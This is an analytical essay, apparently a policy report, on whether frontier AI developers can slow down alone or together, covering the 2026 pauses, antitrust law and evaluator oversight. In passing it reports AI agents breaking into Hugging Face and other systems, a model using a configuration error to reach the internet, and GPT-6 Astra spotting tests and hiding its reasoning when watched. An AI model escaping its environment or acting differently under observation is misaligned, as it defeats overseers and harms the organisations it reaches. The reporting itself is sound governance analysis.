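The longest delay of 2026 also affected a release, that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company at first gave it only to selected users because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, quotes the post.

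Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but Anthropic plausibly did make one. At the usual rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, rivals could be expected to gain almost five points in four months. Anthropic could hold back because it was ahead, and it seems to have traded its lead for caution, as the leader does in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A company in third place would have had no such lead to trade. And because Anthropic already had the finished model, it gave up sales and publicity, but its own engineers could still use the model.

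In the second part of his essay, Amodei makes the broader claim that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this only in part. He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes does not, and sometimes circumstances compel it to act in ways outsiders can't easily see.

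### Pauses after incidents

OpenAI announced a slowdown on 18 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Specifically, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and early signs that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks.

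This partly supports what Altman told the Security Council in September about an earlier slowdown. The slowdown was short, and OpenAI didn't have to give up the product. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), and began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. It would not say when the slowdown had begun or would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which relays a Guardian report.

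The September pause went further. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models while it repaired its defences, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after teams of its own agents had tried to break out of the restricted environments and engineers had fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That means it began on 20 September, three days before Altman promised the Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

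OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A competitor that slowed down in mid-October to follow OpenAI would have been matching a pause that had already ended. In the stag hunt, where each company slows down only if it expects the other to, such a delay could leave one company slowing down alone.

During the same 11 days, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. Withholding a finished model is a sacrifice because the developer has already paid to train it. But OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol just afterwards, so customers who wanted a new model did not have to go to a rival.

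Two competitors also slowed down in these months. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Its models had reached other organisations' systems during tests. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

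A pause that follows an incident is weaker evidence of free choice than one that doesn't. A factory that shuts down to repair a dangerous machine has not shown that it would give up production for the public good, since carrying on would have hurt the business too. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have complained or sued if the company had carried on. The companies also faced political pressure. According to The Insider, Senator Bernie Sanders had asked them to stop developing AI a week before OpenAI's August announcement. Still, these pauses show that competition did not outweigh every other pressure on the companies.

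### Anthropic's November postponement

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. By his account, no incident prompted the delay. He describes it as a proactive step "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the work is not good enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

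According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and wants a law to impose a longer wait on everyone.

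Moving staff away from capabilities work is perhaps the clearest sacrifice. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, most of them from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models) teams, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). More than 100 others are following, and Constantin adds that they include several of the most senior people in capabilities research. The teams they left will still be smaller in January, when the postponement may be over.

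UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports notes in which Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but by no means all, of the time lost to the six-week pause. Customers also had new models to buy. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the announcement.

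Anthropic is also slowing down from a higher speed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Suppose a generation of models used to take 26 weeks and now takes 13. With six weeks added, it would take 19, which is slower than planned but still faster than the year before.

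Outsiders find it hard to check any of this. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose a sham after such a public statement. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, but also supplies the best evidence that the date moved. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, Anthropic had already said that it had recently decided to delay pre-training a new model "for more than a month". Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

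### What revenue can show

On 13 August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI's run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a full year and not money already earned, was more than $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026). On 29 September, Axios put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Taken literally, that is a rise of about three-quarters in 47 days, during which OpenAI paused twice.

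The comparison is unreliable. The two reports may not use the same measure, and the later one appeared during the September pause, so it can't show what happened afterward. OpenAI had also started to release GPT-6 Astra between the two reports, and a new flagship could easily have hidden a loss from the August slowdown. September's revenue came from models that the company had trained before either pause.

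Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) gives a firmer figure, the company's reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. The two figures are consistent. A run rate of $65 billion means about $5.4 billion a month. If August and September each brought in that much, the first seven months averaged $3.2 billion, which is believable for a company growing this fast.

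Anthropic's revenue run rate rose about fourteenfold from July 2025 to July 2026, even though the company held Mythos back for four of those months. This is strong evidence against the claim that any serious delay drives customers away permanently. It doesn't show whether the delay reduced Anthropic's revenue, because nobody can observe what that revenue would have been without the delay.

A rough calculation shows how much a rising figure can hide. Suppose that a six-week delay pushes a company's whole growth curve back by six weeks. The run rate on any later date is then what it would otherwise have been six weeks earlier. If the run rate multiplies by g in a year, the share lost is:

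1 − g^(−6/52)

- With growth like Anthropic's, from $4.5 billion to $65 billion, g is about 14.4 and the loss is 26%.
- With revenue that doubles in a year, g is 2 and the loss is 8%.

In both cases the company would still report record revenue. The first figure is close to a worst case, since a company that delays one model still sells the others, and the loss would shrink as growth slowed. Even so, a company could truthfully say that a delay had lost it a lot of money while its revenue grew rapidly.

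Revenue figures cannot yet show the effect of the November postponement. Anthropic's accounts cover nine months that ended two months before the announcement, and the model would not have earned anything for months even if pre-training had started in November instead of January.

### What the share price can show

Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, the shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. These figures come from an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

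The rise in Anthropic's shares doesn't show that investors reward restraint, because too much else happened that day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. Tech Trenches says the shares were up about 7% in the morning, so the further 8% came in the hours before the close, when such funds tend to buy. Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs, and Mynavi News reports that the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Some buyers may have been betting that Claude would take those companies' business.

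The share price was already volatile. Anthropic sold the shares for $83, and they opened at $111.50 but fell to $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). On the last trading day before the essay, they closed at $91.88, 24% above that low. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay, so a well-informed market had little reason to react to it on 30 November.

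The listing is better evidence. Investors could read in October that Anthropic would delay pre-training by more than a month, and that its safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors. They still bought about 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 that the company had first proposed. So a delay of this length, announced in advance, did not cut Anthropic off from capital, contrary to what one version of the companies' argument would predict. Without the delay, the investors might have paid more, or they might have paid less if they thought that stolen weights or a serious accident would set the company back by more than six weeks.

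### "At a real competitive cost"

A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. The company says that it carried out the September pause "at a real competitive cost" and concludes that developers need shared standards. It gives no figure for lost sales, customers or progress.

The pause probably set OpenAI back somewhat. The company had stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally, so engineers who relied on those models presumably got less done. At most, though, it lost 11 days of the usual rise on Epoch AI's index, or about 0.45 points, which is little for a company at the frontier. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set it back much more, but OpenAI's sentence is about the pause. The known facts therefore support calling the setback "real" but not "large". OpenAI also has a reason to stress the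 setback, because it uses it to argue for rules that would bind its rivals. It could settle the matter by publishing how many customers left or how many days its next model slipped.

### From weeks to a year

Developers can slow down alone for a few weeks and stay at the frontier, but probably not for a year. The longest stop in training, Anthropic's, is to last at least six weeks, and the delays of several months affected only releases. During a short stop, a company's existing models are still nearly as good as anyone else's, but after a year without new training, its best product would be a year old.

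Short delays also add up. A company that releases two generations of models a year and delays each by six weeks loses 12 weeks a year to rivals that don't wait. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At that rate, a company with a three-month lead would lose it in just over a year.

Each company that paused fell less far behind because its rivals paused too. In August and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held something back, so each fell behind the others by less than the length of its own pause. They had not agreed to do this, but it had some of the effect of an agreement. OpenAI's two pauses in training totalled 25 days, more than half the length of Anthropic's six-week pause, though they affected a different stage.

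Google did not hold back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's postponement therefore comes closer to unilateral restraint than the summer's pauses did. If Anthropic decides in January that its safeguards are still not good enough, and Google keeps up its pace, a further delay would be a harder test of restraint than any frontier developer has yet faced.

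## Can competing companies lawfully and credibly agree to slow down?

Anthropic could wait much longer than six weeks without falling behind if Google, OpenAI and the other frontier developers waited too. They could all agree to wait, but the agreement would have to be lawful, and each company would need good reason to believe that the others were keeping to it. Meeting both requirements is hard because a promise precise enough for rivals to rely on is also precise enough for a court to treat as an illegal pact.

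### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
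3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to embedded evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) considers this commitment credible because it requires the company to spend money and give up confidentiality and some freedom to manage. The proposals for coordination among companies and governments, which the newspaper describes as demands, would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

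Amodei left open how the companies would limit their progress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, he suggested that they could cap the computing power used in training, restrict the kinds of training runs, or limit the use of AI to improve AI. In the firm's example of a checkpoint, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain success rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. Amodei also wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

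Musk replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman followed at 12.30 p.m., agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, as Outlook India reported. That evening Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work. None of the three accepted a particular limit, a date, or anyone's authority to judge whether his company had slowed down. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says they "endorsed variations" of the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

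An endorsement shows rivals that a chief executive likes an idea, but it doesn't oblige him to do anything. A conditional pledge obliges him to act once the others it names do. Under a binding commitment, somebody can also penalise him if he doesn't. Musk and Hassabis gave endorsements. Altman added an unconditional promise about evaluators, with no penalty for breaking it. Nobody made a conditional pledge to slow down that day, although the press described the replies as if the industry had agreed to one.

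Hassabis had reportedly come closer in January 2026, when he said he would back a pause if everyone joined. The next month, Semafor's *anthropic eases ai safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that he and Amodei had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. A pledge that depends on everyone commits its maker to little, since one holdout anywhere releases them from it. Rivals could do much more with a narrower pledge, such as a promise to start no training run above a stated size before June if three named companies publish the same promise by February.

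In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would step aside only for a careful project, so the pledge avoids the worry that a careful company would hand the lead to a reckless one. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. The Charter also leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", and antitrust lawyers worry most about agreements in which one company stops competing with another.

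### Why a safety purpose may not save an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Since almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints.

A judge would first ask whether the companies had agreed at all. A company that slows down for its own reasons does not violate section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged the companies had acted alike but gave no facts suggesting an agreement. But companies can agree without signing anything. If one proposes a plan and the others knowingly go along with it, a jury may infer an agreement.

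The judge would then decide which legal standard to apply. Some agreements among competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, are illegal per se, which means that plaintiffs don't have to prove the agreements harmed the market and defendants can't justify them. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. A pact to improve models more slowly looks a lot like a limit on output. If a court saw it as only that, Holland & Knight expects that a safety justification would probably fail.

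Two Supreme Court cases show that a good cause does not excuse an agreement among competitors to restrain competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh this argument even under the rule of reason, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry may not decide otherwise. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal per se, although many people thought the lawyers' cause was just.

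AI companies could try to distinguish their case from the engineers' by arguing that the engineers wanted to stop customers from choosing a cheaper service, whereas a pact on AI would protect outsiders who never chose the product. They could also argue that a common safety standard gives customers a better product, which courts do weigh. That argument is stronger for a rule such as "no release until the model passes these tests" than for "no release before June". Holland & Knight draws a similar contrast between companies that promise to slow down collectively and companies that fund safety research together "while independently determining our development timelines". But the versions that look lawful may not slow anyone down, because a company that passes the tests quickly can release its model the next day, and a company that sets its own timeline can shorten it.

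### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, 3:26-cv-10693). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all individual Americans who have bought subscriptions since 12 September, according to Arab48. They claim that slower improvement makes those subscriptions worth less.

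The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was an offer and that his rivals' replies accepted it. They rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. In the complaint, they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They also argue, from the companies' own statements, that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would need a waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the day after that its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

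Altman's statement is more ambiguous than that. As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he said OpenAI need not wait to begin "the work of providing this confidence", after a sentence about federal safety requirements. He could have meant evaluators and safety tests, which each company can arrange alone. Lehane's remark could be more damaging because it concerns contact between competitors, but that depends on what they discussed. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware reports that the leading laboratories signed it, while Arab48 attributes it to people who work at or lead AI companies. The difference matters because an employee's signature on an open letter doesn't normally commit the employer.

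The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs want damages, which federal antitrust law triples, and an injunction against joint limits on development speed, computing power, training or release dates. If they win, each company could still slow down by itself, but the companies say that doing so would be too damaging and that they need to coordinate.

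The companies did not immediately comment to CBS News, and no court had ruled on the allegations when Arab48 reported the case on 21 September. Defendants in such cases usually start by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint, arguing that the alleged facts would not be a violation even if true. The companies' best argument would be that they had promised very little, since "Dario is right" contains no limit, date or duty. The subscribers would also struggle to show what they had lost in six days, and Google's release of four Gemini 4 models that autumn makes it seem unlikely that the industry was holding back products. But the same facts also weaken the companies' claim to be ready for a joint slowdown.

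The companies might be able to afford the damages. Suppose ten million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a pact made a year of their service worth 5% less. Their loss would be $120 million, or $360 million when tripled. These numbers are invented, but companies with revenue in the tens of billions could pay several times as much. An injunction would do more harm to the pact, since it would stop the companies from carrying it out. Executives could also face up to ten years in prison, because the Justice Department can prosecute violations of section 1 as crimes.

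### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". One argument for a waiver is that a lawyer who can't rule out a criminal charge will advise a client to stay silent, even about matters that a court would probably allow. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes joint research less risky by guaranteeing that courts judge it under the rule of reason, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial for pacing agreements. An agreement to limit speed, which is what would relieve competitive pressure, is also the kind least likely to be legal under current law.

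In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold structured safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The companies can already do a good deal lawfully. Each can hire evaluators, publish its incidents and delay its own models. Together, they can do safety research and lobby for a law, because the courts protect petitions to the government. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, although a favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, from suing.

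Whether companies need an antitrust exemption depends partly on what they want to discuss. Engineers can probably tell a competitor how an agent escaped from its test environment without one, but executives probably need one to agree that nobody starts a larger training run before summer. A waiver limited to "safety conversations" might still be too narrow, because it would cover the executives' talks but not necessarily any resulting limit. Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for staying silent about incidents, but a fairly good one for not agreeing to a joint speed limit.

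Informal government approval would not make such an agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity. Congress would have to pass a law to let AI companies agree on a pace.

### How a coordinated pause would work

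Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out a scheme for a joint pause in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A pause in their scheme starts when tests find a danger, not on a date that somebody chose beforehand:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers hear of the failure and pause related work too.
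4. They study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

The advantage is that a developer does not fall behind by reporting a danger. If Anthropic found that a new model could help make a biological weapon, Google would have to stop similar work too.

Alaga and Schuett consider several ways to hold developers to the pauses. Public pressure could enforce a voluntary scheme, developers could sign a contract, they could all hire one auditor, or a law could require them to pause. A contract gives developers the clearest duties, but it is also the easiest to attack under section 1, because competitors would promise one another to stop work. Hiring one auditor reduces direct contact between developers, but competitors can also make an illegal agreement through an intermediary.

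The trigger for a pause is the weakest part of such a scheme. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that around half the time, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra hadn't clearly failed, so a scheme that stops work only after a clear failure would have allowed its release. If the scheme treated every unclear result as a failure, the industry might be paused most of the time.

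False alarms have a similar effect. Suppose that four developers each test four safe models a year, and that each model has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. One developer then has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁴). If every alarm stops all four developers, each faces a 56% chance of at least one needless pause (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Companies would then want milder tests, or a second test before anyone stops, and either change would raise the chance that a dangerous model gets through.

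The scheme can also fail because of who joins and how a pause ends. A developer outside it gains on the members during each pause. A member that is behind can catch up during the pause through work the rules still allow, while the leader, with a finished model to sell, has the most reason to avoid a failing result. If each member judges for itself whether it has met the safety threshold, the first to resume puts the others under the same pressure as before.

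### What embedded evaluators could catch

A company that wanted to cheat on a pause could start a forbidden training run, record it as something else, or let an unreleased model do more research than the agreement allowed. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. So somebody inside has to compare what the company says with its records. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators can check this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

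Evaluators could add up the time all the company's chips spent on training, running experiments and serving customers, and look for time that nobody can explain. They could also read the plans for training runs and ask engineers what they were working on. The longer a company cheats, the harder it is to hide. If evaluators examine a random tenth of the company's training jobs, they have a 10% chance of catching one forbidden job but a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Building a frontier model takes many jobs and many people, so a new generation of models would be harder to hide than a few extra experiments.

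According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and internal tools much like those of its own risk team in October 2026. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without asking permission. Anthropic may require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). A company would therefore have trouble stopping evaluators with these rights from revealing a breach.

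The evaluators generally can't see the models' architecture, though. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Access to the architecture would matter in a pact that limited computing power, because a better architecture can produce a more capable model from the same number of chips, allowing a company to speed up without exceeding its limit. A limit on the rate of progress would be even harder to check because it requires measuring the frontier, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can do that.

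Six people is also a very small team. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because keeping up with internal documents will take most of their time. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic cites as a model, have whole teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of practice. Krell sells security services, but that doesn't weaken his point about numbers.

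Rivals must also trust the evaluators. The American Conservative says that METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It adds that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. This doesn't show that METR or Accenture would hide a breach, but even an honest evaluator can't reassure a competitor that suspects it of favouring its host. OpenAI and Anthropic might each insist on choosing the other's evaluators.

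Anthropic's arrangement so far lets outsiders check only Anthropic. A pact would need a similar team of evaluators in every member company, and a way to tell the other members promptly whether that company had kept to the limit. A simple yes or no might be enough, and it would give competitors little product information to misuse. OpenAI announced the end of its September pause 22 days late, whereas an embedded team could report a restart the next morning. The evaluators couldn't order anyone to stop, but they could give rivals the prompt warning that a shared slowdown depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

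### The record of voluntary promises

The best-known call for a joint pause came from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023. Its open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Bengio and Musk both signed. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and in July Musk introduced his own new competing company, xAI.

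The proposed pause failed to persuade companies before coordination could become the obstacle. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other chief executives thought the same, they would have refused even with a perfect guarantee that everyone else would stop. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether companies that want a slowdown can agree on one. By his account, today's models are worth studying, so that reason for refusing no longer applies.

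Companies have kept their softer promises unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the Biden administration collected from 2023 onwards. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The researchers scored what companies had disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would score badly. Competitors in a pact would likewise be unable to tell whether a silent company was keeping its word.

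At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, which is close to a promise to pause. Anthropic signed this and in February 2026 dropped the matching rule from its own policy. Each signatory set its own thresholds and could change them later, so a company could loosen its rules without openly breaking its word. An agreement to slow down would have the same flaw if it let its members set and change their own thresholds.

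The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

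The accord goes further than Altman's and Musk's posts because it includes measures that a journalist or shareholder can check for, such as an outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gives them a public reason to talk but does not exempt them from the Sherman Act.

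The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The quoted text sets no limit on training, internal use or release, so all six companies could keep every promise in the accord without slowing down.

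## Could governments set a pace that binds every developer, China's included?

The White House accord did not set a speed limit with a penalty for exceeding it, as a law could. Employees of the AI companies had already asked for government action in July 2026, in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a phrase Amodei later used for his own essays. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the letter as a call for governments to "pace" frontier development. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* cite a July statement on competitive pressure that seems to be this letter. If so, the employees cited competitive pressure, as their chief executives did, but addressed governments, which can bind every company at once. The letter also qualifies Coxon's picture of a resigned workforce, since some employees publicly asked for a way to slow down.

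If a law delays every developer equally, customers have no newer model to switch to, so the delay only postpones a company's income. The law also lowers the reward for cheating, because a company gains little by finishing a forbidden model that a regulator can keep off the market. But a company can still profit from a forbidden model without selling it, by using it to build the next one.

By December 2026 there were three main sets of proposals. Bengio had asked the Security Council for licensing and liability insurance. On 30 November Amodei published principles for a federal law, and a few hours later Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds.

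| Instrument | What it limits | Who measures | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences (Bengio) | Work done without permission | A licensing authority | Stay just below the size that needs a licence |
| Liability insurance (Bengio) | Nothing directly; it makes risk expensive | Insurers and courts | Buy less cover than the damage could cost |
| Power to block models (Amodei) | Training, internal use or release | Agencies or licensed testers | A model that behaves better when tested |
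| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Use of a new model to build the next | Evaluators who read company records | Call capabilities work safety work |
| Capability thresholds (OpenAI) | Progress without matching safeguards | Not settled | Improve the model after pre-training |

### Licences and insurance

Under a licensing system, a developer may not proceed until an authority is satisfied with its safeguards. The authority sets the pace by how much proof it demands and how quickly it reviews it. It also has to decide who needs a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that a rule based on a model's characteristics, such as the computing power used to train it, may soon be out of date. A model's abilities increasingly come from the software around it and the computing power used to run it, and a measure of training compute includes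 neither. They would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. A company couldn't then avoid regulation by keeping each model just under a threshold, though the rule might miss a small firm that achieved a great deal with little money.

Mandatory insurance can give developers a reason to do safety work without anyone measuring their pace. In his September essay, Amodei fears that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage. Insuring all of it would cost at least $3 billion a year. If $500 million of safety work halved the chance, the company would save $1.5 billion in premiums, so the work would pay for itself whatever its rivals did. But if the law required only $10 billion of cover, the premium would be about $100 million, and the same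 work would save only $50 million.

No insurer could pay for the worst outcomes, and nobody knows how likely they are. A columnist in The New Indian Express points out that the usual estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the median answer in a survey, which is not a sound basis for an insurance premium. He also responds to Sacks's claim that liability already makes companies pay for misbehaving models. Liability covers harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which customers' choices don't address, but courts act only after the harm is done.

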